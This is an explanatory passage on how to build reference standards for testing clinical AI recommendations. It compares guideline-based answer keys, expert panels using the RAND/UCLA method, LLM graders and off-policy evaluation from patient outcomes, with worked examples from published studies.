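Listing the required actions also means discarding part of the guideline. In *Clinical indicators for common paediatric conditions*, Wiles, Hooper and colleagues (2019) describe a key they made for auditing the medical records of Australian children. They started with 1,098 recommendations from 121 guidelines and ended with 234 indicators, each naming a group of patients and the care they should receive. They dropped recommendations worded with "may", "could" or "consider", because an auditor could not tell whether a doctor had complied. They also dropped actions that doctors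 were unlikely to write down. The remaining indicators cover the firmer parts of the guidelines, so a good score against such a key is weak evidence about decisions that the guidelines leave to the doctor.

For the audit, the team split the indicators into 597 items, 92% of which were used to detect necessary care that a child had not received. An AI scored against these items would lose marks for omitting care but seldom for recommending too much.

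### The BMJ Best Practice pipeline

Google's researchers automated the whole process. Their source was BMJ Best Practice, an online reference work for clinicians that summarises guidelines and other evidence in a "monograph" on each condition. They used 436 monographs (354 US and 82 international editions).

An LLM from Google's Gemini family converted each monograph's treatment section into a decision tree. If the text recommended either drug A or drug B, the LLM listed them as alternatives. If it recommended A and B together, the LLM entered them as two separate requirements. If it reserved B for patients in whom A had failed, the LLM put B on a later branch. The key therefore includes the alternatives named in the monograph.

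The researchers then told the LLM to invent patients, rather than taking them from medical records, and to make each one fit a particular branch and rule out the neighbouring ones. After automated checks, they had 32,621 scenarios, from which they drew a core set of 3,200, with 800 each on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Using invented patients avoids missing data and disputes over which branch applies, but it also removes most of the reasons a doctor might have for departing from the guideline. An AI could do well on these scenarios and still put real patients on the wrong branch.

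Another Gemini model graded the answers, and only a score of 4 counted as adherent. The best model reached 84.6% adherence with web search and a step that merged four draft answers. It reached 96.2% when the researchers gave it the relevant extract from the monograph. Some of the remaining errors came from strict grading of secondary details, so even a careful reader of the monograph might not score 100%.

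The researchers compared the grader with doctors on 200 AI-written plans, and their scores matched on 178 (89%). Most of the plans were good, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.67 when calculated from the paper's counts. Of the 42 plans the doctors rated below 4, the grader rated 13 as adherent. Agreement on new plans could well be lower, because the doctors had seen an earlier version of the grader's scores before giving their own, and the researchers had adjusted the grader to fit these same 200 plans.

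### Which edition counts

BMJ Best Practice has regional editions and frequent updates, so the researchers could also test whether an AI follows the right version. They wrote 731 pairs of scenarios for which the US and international editions differ, and 630 scenarios about recommendations that changed in the US editions between December 2025 and September 2026. Of the 283 US topics revised in those nine months, 140 had clinically important changes.

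Seven Gemini models followed the updated guidelines in about 71% of the 630 scenarios. Giving them the new guidelines raised this by 15 percentage points, while giving them the old ones lowered every model's score. In the regional scenarios, the models scored 11.1 points higher when the patient was in the United States.

A retrospective study also has to choose which edition of a guideline to use. The hospital's researchers should judge a prescription from last January by the guideline in force then, since the doctor could not have followed advice that did not yet exist. But they want the AI to follow the current guideline once doctors start using the AI. Scoring the doctors and the AI against the same edition may put one of them at a disadvantage.

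### Doctors' scores with and without AI

Nine primary care doctors took part in a further test with 200 scenarios. For each scenario, one doctor wrote a plan, read the AI's recommendation and could then revise the plan. The share of adherent plans rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% in the specialist scenarios. The revisions raised the scores of 51 plans and lowered the scores of six.

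The study had no control group of doctors who took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may have come from extra time. The doctors' starting score may have been low partly because more than half of the scenarios concerned hospital or specialist care, which primary care doctors don't usually provide, and because busy doctors write short notes. An LLM can easily produce a long list of tests, and the grading penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests. By the same grading, 163 of the AI's own 200 plans (81.5%) were adherent, so doctors would have scored higher by copying the AI than by using their judgement. The study shows that the AI helped doctors write plans closer to BMJ Best Practice, but patients might not have done any better on those plans.

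### CancerGUIDE and real patients

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used real patient records instead. Thirteen cancer doctors read the files of 121 people with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, and traced each patient's path through the guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. The files averaged about 55,000 characters, and each took a doctor 46.5 minutes, which comes to nearly $400 per patient at $500 an hour.

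Unell and colleagues decided against using the treatment each patient received as the reference, although it would have taken much less work. Their reason was that real decisions often depend on things outside the guideline, such as a patient's preferences, the drugs available, a hospital's own protocols and the doctor's experience.

They did not abandon the treatment received completely. Their instructions asked the doctors to trace the care that the patient had actually had and to flag it if it broke the guideline. The doctors supplied the next step themselves only if the patient had not yet reached a final recommendation. For many patients, then, the reference is still what the treating team did, plus a specialist's judgement that the guideline allows it. If the care broke the guideline, the correct answer is "non-compliant", and an AI that named the recommended treatment instead would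 presumably get no credit. (The instructions also call the patients "synthetic", although the paper describes the records as real and de-identified.)

The study used two measures. Path overlap is the Jaccard score between the decision points on the LLM's path and those on the doctor's. Treatment match is the share of patients for whom the final recommendation is the same. The best of the LLMs, all from 2025 or earlier, had a path overlap of 0.48 and a treatment match of 36%.

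Those scores look less poor when compared with the agreement between doctors. Two doctors independently read 11 of the files and agreed on seven, though with so few files, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Two of the four disagreements were about whether past care had complied with the guideline. In the third, one doctor made assumptions that went beyond the file, and in the fourth, one got the cancer stage wrong. Even an explicit guideline can give an unreliable reference if specialists cannot agree on which part of it applies to a patient.

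### What guidelines leave out

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to using guidelines as a reference even when everyone applies them correctly. Guidelines have to be simple enough for people to use, so they omit many unusual circumstances. They go out of date because expert committees take years to revise them. They are also meant to set general professional standards, which may not include the best plan for a particular patient. In American law, following a guideline can help protect a doctor who is sued, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. An answer taken from a guideline may therefore be easy to defend without being the best one.

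One of their two main cases concerns a 28-year-old woman who had been in hospital nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas (pancreatitis). She didn't drink, and nobody could find the cause. Genetic tests found an unusual variant in one copy of her CFTR gene. Severe faults in this gene cause cystic fibrosis, and some research links milder ones to pancreatitis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on the protein the gene produces, and the attacks stopped. This use was off-label, meaning regulators had not approved the drug for her condition.

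Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question about whether ivacaftor would help her. They consider the correct answer to be that it would, with low certainty. They then ran the automated checks from RxQA, a set of questions about medicines, in which an LLM compares each proposed answer with the drug's official label. The LLM wrongly approved "ineffective" and rejected the other answers, because the checks treated the label as the truth. When they also gave it the published case report, it chose the correct answer. It still judged the drug ineffective for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so the report had not simply biased it towards ivacaftor.

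This case is good evidence against using drug labels as a reference for treatment, because labels don't cover off-label use, which makes up 30% to 80% of prescribing in some fields. It is weaker evidence against using guidelines, which can recommend off-label drugs. The case also involves only one patient, who might have recovered anyway. In RxQA, pharmacists also check the questions, and they might have caught the error.

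The other case is closer to ordinary practice. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat had swollen feet and often missed her pills. Her drugs included diltiazem for her heart, furosemide to remove excess fluid, and potassium. Diltiazem can cause swelling. Her doctors had been treating the swelling with furosemide, which had made her low potassium worse. Doctors call it a prescribing cascade when they mistake one drug's side effect for a new problem and prescribe another drug for it.

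A scan then showed that her heart was pumping more weakly. Her doctor replaced diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug to a once-daily form. Her swelling and heart condition improved. Kaul and Khurshid put the same case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and journals. It advised more furosemide and two additional drugs, and described its plan as "guideline-directed". Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines rarely address cascades, because fixing one means undoing an earlier decision, whereas a decision tree leads forward from the patient's current state.

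Guidelines account for only part of the problem here. American heart failure guidelines advise against diltiazem when the heart pumps this weakly, so a key built from them would have given credit for stopping it, though not because of the swelling. But the key would probably also have marked the doctor down for leaving out the two additional drugs, even though the patient was struggling to take the pills she had.

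### Why researchers still use them

Guidelines have practical advantages that the other references lack. Anyone who doubts a score can check the guideline passage behind it, but can't check a doctor's unrecorded reasons. Each edition is dated, so researchers can rescore an AI's stored answers when the advice changes. An AI whose answers depart from accepted standards would also be hard to introduce in a hospital. Kaul and Khurshid respond to this last argument that AI should help resolve the uncertainties in medical evidence instead of repeating them. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't provide a better reference for a hospital's current study.

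Many guideline recommendations rest on agreement among experts rather than on evidence, as did 76% of the items in the Australian children's audit. The hospital's researchers could grade the evidence for each recommendation and report separate scores for those with strong and weak evidence.

They can also examine departures individually. Suppose the AI departs from the guideline for 150 of the 1,000 patients. The two specialists could read those files and sort the departures into those with a good reason in the record, those the guideline doesn't address, and mistakes. They would find a prescribing cascade at this stage if the AI had spotted it. To find any it missed, the specialists should also read a random sample of the cases where the AI followed the guideline.

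### How often doctors follow guidelines

Doctors often depart from guidelines. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) checked the records of 6,712 adults against 439 indicators drawn from guidelines and research, and found that patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care. *CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) used similar methods in Australia and found that patients received appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 health care encounters. The rate ranged from 13% for alcohol dependence to 90% for coronary artery disease.

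These figures don't mean that more than 40% of care was wrong. The Australian study counted any undocumented action as not done. The nurses who read the records also had to use judgement, and their scores agreed only moderately with their trainer's (kappa 0.50). Some departures were much worse than others. Doctors used four recommended risk calculators only 1% of the time, which may not matter much if they judged the risk well without them. A much more serious departure was that they responded appropriately to dangerously high blood pressure at only 5% of 40 encounters.

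Mackay (2012), in a letter about *CareTrack*, objects that compliance is not the same as quality. He describes a patient whose blood pressure has been well controlled for 15 years, without side effects, on a beta-blocker, an older type of drug. *CareTrack* would apparently have counted this care as inappropriate, but as appropriate if the doctor had switched the patient to a newer drug that caused a cough. Earl Steinberg of Johns Hopkins University similarly warned against concluding from the American study that patients had only a 50–50 chance of adequate care, though he thought care was considerably worse than it should be (California Healthline, *About 55% of U.S. Patients Receive Recommended Care, Rand Study Finds*).

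Good reasons cannot explain all the departures, however. Runciman and colleagues had already excluded cases in which the recommended treatment would have been unsafe, such as beta-blockers for people with a history of asthma. Macquarie University's *CareTrack Kids study assessed healthcare for kids* gives the example of doctors prescribing antibiotics for children's colds against the guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid cite a study in which doctors seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. They suggest that the doctors were tailoring the care more carefully, but the doctors may also have been less rigorous with their families.

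Comparing an AI's 84.6% on the BMJ Best Practice scenarios with the 55% to 57% in these studies does not show that the AI gives better care. The AI wrote plans for invented patients who fitted the guideline, while the doctors had to deliver care to real patients, some of whom missed appointments or refused treatment.

The adherence rates show how much guidelines and doctors' decisions can differ as references. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for 100 patients and their doctors prescribe it to 57. An AI that recommends it for all 100 scores 100% against the guideline and 57% against the doctors' decisions. Neither score measures how many of the other 43 patients had a good reason not to take the drug.

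## Using expert panels as the reference

A panel of specialists could read the files of those 43 patients and judge whether each had a good reason not to take the drug. No one can determine this from the drug chart and the guideline. Specialists can also accept several plans, reject one that follows the guideline but would harm the patient, and treat a forgotten blood test as less serious than a dangerous dose. The panels in the Bangkok and online clinic studies worked this way.

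A panel's verdict is still an opinion, however, and it deserves more or less weight depending on how the researchers run the panel.

### Running a panel

The hospital's panel has only two specialists so far, so it has no majority when they disagree. Adding people helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three specialists each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all trained in the same department and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

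Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, recommend panels of seven to fifteen members, enough for a range of views but few enough for everyone to take part. They usually prefer a mix of specialties, because single-specialty panels tend to approve more uses of a procedure. An American panel on heart procedures had three surgeons, three cardiologists who perform the less invasive alternative to surgery, one other cardiologist and two general physicians. For the antibiotic study, the hospital could invite infection specialists, emergency doctors, an intensive care doctor and a pharmacist, none with ties to the company selling the AI.

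Every panel member should see the same file, which ends at time zero and omits the patient's outcome. If members judge finished plans, they should see the AI's and the doctor's plans without labels. They should give their first ratings alone, because otherwise the most senior or most talkative member can decide the result.

Hiding who wrote each plan may not be enough to make the comparison fair. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists at the University of Florida rated bowel cancer treatment plans without knowing which came from an AI called GatorOnco and which came from oncologists' notes in patients' records. The AI's plans scored slightly higher overall, but there was no clear difference in how correct or up to date they were. The oncologists also found the AI's plans better organised and easier to read, which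 may explain part of their higher score. Putting every plan into the same template, with the drug, dose, route, length of treatment and tests, could avoid this problem.

The researchers also need to decide in advance what to do when panel members disagree. They can ask a senior colleague to choose one of the panel's answers, which gives a simpler reference but hides the disagreement, or they can record that the panel did not agree.

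Readers need to know how well a panel's members agreed, and on what. In Cao, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine*, six specialists scored rehabilitation plans for 48 real cases from a Chinese casebook. After practising on sample cases, they saw five plans by LLMs and the casebook's own plan for each case, in random order and without labels. The best LLM, Grok-4, averaged 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the casebook's plans.

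Cao and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the differences in scores come from the plans and near 0 if they come from the raters. It was 0.75 for the total score, which they call good, but this figure is for the average of six specialists. A single specialist's scores would be much less reliable, at about 0.33 by a standard formula. Agreement also depended on the question. It was 0.63 across all six specialists for how well a plan suited the individual patient, but only 0.27 between the two who read the cases in English.

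### Rating every option with the RAND/UCLA method

A specialist who would accept three different antibiotics can name only one if researchers ask for the best plan. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method avoids this by having a panel rate every option. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to measure how often patients had unnecessary procedures or missed necessary ones. In this method, a treatment is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

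Fitch and colleagues describe two rounds of rating. Panel members first read a review of the research and rate each option at home from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each member gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of everyone's, and after a discussion, members rate the options again individually. The moderator doesn't push for a consensus. The meeting is meant to separate real differences of opinion from ratings given because someone was tired or misunderstood the question.

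An option is appropriate if its median (middle) rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel members disagree, the option is uncertain whatever its median. Under a common rule for panels of nine, they disagree if at least three ratings are between 1 and 3 and at least three are between 7 and 9. The table applies this rule to invented ratings for a patient with moderately severe pneumonia and no allergies.

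| Option | Nine ratings | Median | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone and azithromycin | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Appropriate |
| Levofloxacin | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Doxycycline alone | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | Uncertain, because members disagree |
| Meropenem | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |

If each member had named a single favourite, ceftriaxone with azithromycin would probably have been the top choice, and an AI that recommended levofloxacin would have been marked wrong. With these ratings, both treatments earn full credit. Levofloxacin and doxycycline have the same median rating, but the panel was divided only over doxycycline. The researchers could report such uncertain recommendations separately instead of counting them as right or wrong.

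An optional further round deals with omissions by having members rate how necessary each appropriate treatment is. A treatment is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the benefit is not small. An AI would then lose marks for recommending something inappropriate or leaving out something necessary, but not for leaving out a treatment that is merely appropriate. In the pneumonia example, it is necessary to give one of the two appropriate regimens, but neither is necessary individually because the other would do.

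Panels usually rate types of patient, because rating every option for every individual patient would be exhausting. With eight antibiotics and 1,000 patients, each member would have to make 8,000 ratings. At 150 to 200 ratings an hour, the pace Fitch and colleagues suggest for practised members, that would take 40 to 53 hours per round. Grouping patients by four levels of severity, three kinds of allergy, two levels of kidney function and two levels of resistance risk gives 48 types and 384 ratings, or about two to two and a half hours of work. The researchers can then match each patient to a type.

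Having panel members rate an average patient of each type saves work but loses some of the panel's value, because a frail man who can't swallow tablets gets the same ratings as everyone else in his group. The hospital could have specialists read the files of patients for whom the AI's recommendation was rated inappropriate, along with a random sample of the others.

The standard definition of "appropriate" also fits antibiotics imperfectly. It is based on benefits and harms, but its examples, such as death, pain and time off work, don't include the resistance that a broad-spectrum drug may cause in other patients. If the hospital wants its panel to count that harm, it has to say so in the instructions.

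A different panel might also produce a different answer key, especially where there is little research. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three randomly chosen panels agreed less about hysterectomy than three similar panels did about heart procedures, for which there was much stronger evidence. Having a second panel rate a sample of the patient types would show how much the AI's score depends on which experts were chosen.

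### Re-examining only the disagreements

Rechecking only the cases where an AI and a panel disagree (discrepant analysis) can make the AI's score less accurate, even if the second review is perfect. Suppose the question is whether each of 1,000 patients needs an antibiotic, and a careful enough reviewer can always tell.

| | Patients | First score | After rechecking disagreements | After rechecking everyone |
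|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and panel both right | 800 | Right | Right | Right |
| AI and panel both wrong | 80 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Only the AI right | 40 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Only the panel right | 80 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| AI's score | | 88% | 92% | 84% |

The AI is actually right for 84% of patients. Its first score is higher because it counts 80 mistakes shared with the panel as correct. Correctly rechecking the 120 disagreements adds 40 correct answers to the score but leaves the 80 shared mistakes in place, so the score moves further from the truth.

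Rechecking a random tenth of the agreements would largely solve the problem. Those 88 files would include about eight shared mistakes. Each represents ten patients, so the researchers would subtract about 80 from the 920 and get 84%. The reviewers should read these files mixed in with the disagreements, without knowing which are which.

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) rechecked some of their disagreements but kept the result separate from their main analysis. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital looked for errors in 213 outpatient prescriptions. Each prescription was checked once by a pharmacist working alone and once by a pharmacist who saw warnings from an LLM. For the reference, two supervising pharmacists judged all the prescriptions separately, without seeing any results, and a more senior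 colleague settled their differences. This panel found 62 inappropriate prescriptions.

The panel then reviewed again, this time without blinding, the prescriptions it had judged appropriate but the study's checks had flagged. It reclassified three as inappropriate, bringing the total to 65 in an "extended" reference.

| | Original reference (62) | Extended reference (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, pharmacist alone | 82.6% | 84.0% |
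| Accuracy, pharmacist with LLM | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Sensitivity, pharmacist alone | 55% | 57% |
| Sensitivity, pharmacist with LLM | 98% | 98% |

The recheck raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points both with and without the LLM, because both checks had flagged all three prescriptions. If only the pharmacist with the LLM had flagged them, the recheck would have increased the LLM's apparent benefit. Liu and colleagues report both versions, so readers can see that the recheck made little difference and can rely on the blinded reference if they prefer.

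This safeguard is only partial because the panel did not re-examine prescriptions that it had passed and nobody had flagged, so an error that everyone missed still counts as a success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge "some incorporation bias" in the extended version. The original reference may also share errors with the LLM, which worked from medicine package leaflets. These leaflets are legally binding for prescribing in China, and the supervising pharmacists may have relied on them too. If so, both could have rejected an off-label prescription supported by good evidence.

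### How the same labels fit very different accuracies

Kaul and Khurshid use data from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing LLMs, to show that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Clinicians wrote the marking criteria, and an LLM, GPT-4.1, applies them. To validate this marking, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's yes-or-no labels with clinicians' labels and concluded that the model had reached clinician-level agreement.

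Kaul and Khurshid used the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors, which gave 10,210 clinician labels. With no other record of the correct labels, they constructed two possible sets and calculated how accurate GPT-4.1 and the clinicians would be under each.

In the first version, when all three labels match, that label is correct, and in every other case the correct label is the opposite of GPT-4.1's. In the second version, GPT-4.1 is always right. The last two columns of the table count the clinician labels that would be correct.

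| GPT-4.1 | The two clinicians | Cases | Correct labels, first version | Correct labels, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 | 6,350 | 6,350 |
| Yes | Split | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Yes | Both no | 246 | 492 | 0 |
| No | Both yes | 221 | 442 | 0 |
| No | Split | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| No | Both no | 205 | 410 | 410 |
| Total | | 5,105 | 8,952 | 8,018 |

When the two clinicians disagree with each other, one of them is right whichever answer is correct, so those rows are the same in both versions. The difference comes from the 467 cases in which both clinicians disagreed with GPT-4.1.

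In the first version, GPT-4.1 is right only in the 3,380 unanimous cases (3,175 + 205), or 66.2% of all cases. The clinicians are right in 8,952 of 10,210 labels, or 87.7% (the paper prints 87.6%). In the second version, GPT-4.1 scores 100% and the clinicians 78.5%. The same labels are therefore consistent with GPT-4.1 being either much worse or much better than the clinicians as a marker.

Neither version is likely to be true, and the truth may not lie between them, since all three markers could be wrong even when they agree. GPT-4.1 can still seem as good as a clinician because, in the raw labels, it matched a clinician 78.5% of the time, while the two clinicians matched each other 75.4% of the time. A marker can reach that level by following the majority view, whether or not that view is correct. Finding out who was right would require checking a sample of both disputed and undisputed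 answers against other evidence, such as trial results.

Panels may also add less to guidelines than researchers hope. Kaul and Khurshid examined a later version of the test, HealthBench Professional, and traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on medical facts and decisions to a guideline or similar document. They suspect that experts writing marking criteria rely on such documents instead of their full experience. The task may partly explain this, since a criterion that cites a guideline is easy to defend. Specialists who read one patient's file and rate several plans might use more of their own judgement.

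### Ten dermatologists and an AI judge

The choice of judge can also change which plans look best. In *Divergent Realities*, Sengupta and Panda (2025) asked ten dermatologists in India and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to write short treatment plans for five invented patients. One was a woman with acne who hoped to become pregnant soon. Another LLM rewrote all 60 plans in a similar style and length, and the researchers checked that no clinical details had changed. Each dermatologist scored the other participants' plans from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same plans with the same instructions.

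| | Dermatologists' scores | Gemini's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the ten dermatologists | 7.62 | 6.79 |
| Average for the two AIs | 7.16 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o's rank out of 12 | 6th | 2nd |
| o3's rank out of 12 | 11th | 1st |

Sengupta and Panda suggest that o3 proposed newer treatments that the dermatologists found unfamiliar or impractical in India, and that Gemini recognised the evidence behind them. That is possible, but Gemini may equally have favoured plans similar to those it would have written. The patients were fictional, so there were no treatment outcomes to show whether Gemini or the dermatologists were right.

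The paper's own table doesn't support its description of the two rankings as a near-perfect inversion. Among the ten human authors, the rank correlation between the dermatologists' scores and Gemini's is about −0.04, so the two rankings were essentially unrelated. The colleague the dermatologists scored highest came second to last with Gemini, but both put the same person last. The dermatologists and Gemini therefore disagreed about the human plans as well as about whether humans or AIs wrote better ones.

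Chance may account for some of this, because Gemini scored each plan only once and each author had only five plans. The dermatologists' scores agreed moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56. Both comparisons between humans and AIs have a p-value of 0.0313, or 1/32. This is the lowest that a one-sided version of the test can give with five cases, so the differences probably went the same way in all five.

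Human experts do not always prefer human plans. The rehabilitation specialists in Cao and colleagues' study scored four of the five LLMs above the casebook. The two studies differed in several ways that could matter. The dermatologists judged plans by their peers, all cut to a similar length. The rehabilitation specialists compared full LLM plans with extracts from a book, and the paper describes no step to equalise their length.

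### Language models as graders

Researchers use LLMs as graders because specialists are slow and expensive. If the hospital wanted to test twenty versions of its AI's instructions on 1,000 patients, it would have 20,000 plans to grade. An LLM could grade them in hours, but the researchers would first need to compare its grades with doctors' grades.

Researchers should compare a grader with doctors on plans that were not used to adjust it, and on every kind of plan it will have to grade. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study, compared its grader with doctors only on AI-written plans, then used it to score plans by primary care doctors. Suppose an AI and a group of doctors each write 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are poor. A grader passes all the good plans, but fluent writing leads it to pass six of the AI's poor plans and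 only two of the doctors'. The AI would score 86% and the doctors 82%, although their plans were equally good. There is no evidence that this happened in Google's study, but a comparison on AI plans alone could not have revealed it.

A grader's consistency is easier to test than its accuracy. When the Google team had its grader score the same plans again, 98.5% of the scores were identical. This shows that the grader doesn't score at random, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

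LLM graders can also be biased towards long answers, which adds to the advantage long plans already have when the answer key mainly penalises omissions. Researchers can rewrite plans to a similar length, as Sengupta and Panda did, or vary the length and see whether the scores change. In Google's checks, which varied the length of the answers as well as the order and layout of the material, 95.5% to 97.0% of the scores stayed the same. That is reassuring about padding, but needless scans and referrals change a plan's content as well as its length. The hospital could check for this problem by adding a few unnecessary tests to some good plans and seeing whether the grader lowers the plans' scores.

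A harder problem is that the grader and the AI may make the same mistakes, particularly if they come from the same company. In the Google study, Gemini models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. If they all misread a passage in the same way, a wrong answer would get full marks. A grader from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since LLMs are trained on much of the same text. The hospital's panel should therefore grade a random sample of the plans itself, including some that the LLM passed.

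A newer grader may not help if the error is in the document it checks answers against. When Kaul and Khurshid repeated their ivacaftor test with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both approved the same wrong answer that the older model had approved.

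## Using patient outcomes as the reference

A doctor's decision, a guideline and a panel's verdict are all opinions about treatment. Patients care more about whether they get better, and hospital records often show who died, who went home after three days and who came back with the same infection. The hospital's researchers might therefore ask whether patients do better on the antibiotics their AI recommends.

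But the records don't show how a patient would have fared on another treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, also raises this problem. Researchers can only compare groups, such as patients who received the treatment the AI recommends and patients who received something else, and the groups may have differed before treatment began.

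### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

Suppose a drug has no effect. Doctors give it to 20 of 100 patients with mild illness and 80 of 100 with severe illness. With or without the drug, 10% of the mildly ill patients and 40% of the severely ill patients die.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild patients | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
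| 100 severe patients | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The treated patients die twice as often as the others, although the drug does nothing. This is confounding by indication, in which the illness that leads doctors to prescribe the drug also makes patients more likely to die. A drug that works can look harmful for the same reason. If this drug cut deaths among severe patients from 40% to 30%, 26% of the treated patients would still die, compared with 16% of the untreated.

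An AI that advised against the drug for everyone would appear to save lives, because patients who didn't receive the drug died at less than half the rate of those who did. Confounding can also favor treatment. Surgeons often decline to operate on people who are too frail, so an AI that always recommended surgery would also look good.

Comparing mild patients with mild and severe with severe removes the error here, but only because the table records who was severely ill.

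### Off-policy evaluation

A rule for choosing treatments is called a policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under one policy, such as the AI's, from the records of patients whose doctors followed another. The most common method is importance sampling. In the example, it can estimate the death rate if nobody received the drug:

1. Researchers estimate how often doctors withheld the drug from each kind of patient. The answer is 80% for mild patients and 20% for severe ones.
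2. They keep only the patients whose treatment matched the policy, which leaves 80 mild and 20 severe patients.
3. They give each a weight, which is the chance of that treatment under the new policy divided by its chance under the doctors' policy. This is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a mild patient and 1/0.2 = 5 for a severe one.
4. They average the outcomes using these weights.

The 80 mild patients now count as 100, and so do the 20 severe ones. The weighted deaths are 8 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 50 out of 200, or 25%. This matches the death rate under the doctors' policy, as it should when the drug has no effect. Weighting by the chance of having a test corrects verification bias in the same way.

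The method needs two assumptions. The first, no unmeasured confounding, means that the files contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If severity were missing from the files, doctors would seem to have withheld the drug from half of all patients. Everyone would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would go back to 16%, with nothing in the data to reveal the mistake. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses that no statistical test can confirm this assumption, so people who know the disease have to judge whether anything important is missing.

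The other assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving what the AI recommends. If doctors had given the drug to all the severe patients, there would be no untreated severe patients to weight up. The calculation would use only mild patients and predict a death rate of 10%.

Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 100 untreated patients have an effective sample size of 200²/625 = 64.

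### Why long sequences leave so few patients

An antibiotic for pneumonia is mostly one decision. Patients with sepsis in intensive care need a new decision every few hours about fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Researchers then multiply the ratios for all the steps to get a patient's weight:

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_T/q_T)

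At each of the T steps in a stay, p is the chance that the AI's policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and q is the chance that the doctors would. Many AIs name a single treatment, so p is either 1 or 0, and one mismatch gives the whole stay a weight of zero. If doctors made the AI's choice 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about 1% of patients would receive the AI's choice at all 13 steps (0.7¹³).

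With R as the patient's outcome, for instance +100 for survival and −100 for death, there are two common ways to estimate the value V of the policy for N patients:

Plain estimator: V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Weighted estimator: V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The plain version is right on average if the assumptions hold, but it can vary widely because a few patients with rare treatments get very large weights. Gottesman and colleagues obtained values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted version always stays within the range but introduces some bias. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare (2021)* also describes this tradeoff. An estimate within the range can still mislead. If only one patient's treatment matched the AI's choices throughout, and that patient survived, the weighted estimate would be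 +100, which would imply that no patient would die under the AI's policy.

Gottesman and colleagues tried these methods on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the public hospital database MIMIC-IV. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received everything that the learned policy recommended. These patients were also unusual, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods in intensive care compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

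The weighted method then absurdly ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The calculation had kept only patients who went through intensive care without either treatment, and they tend to be the least ill.

### The AI Clinician

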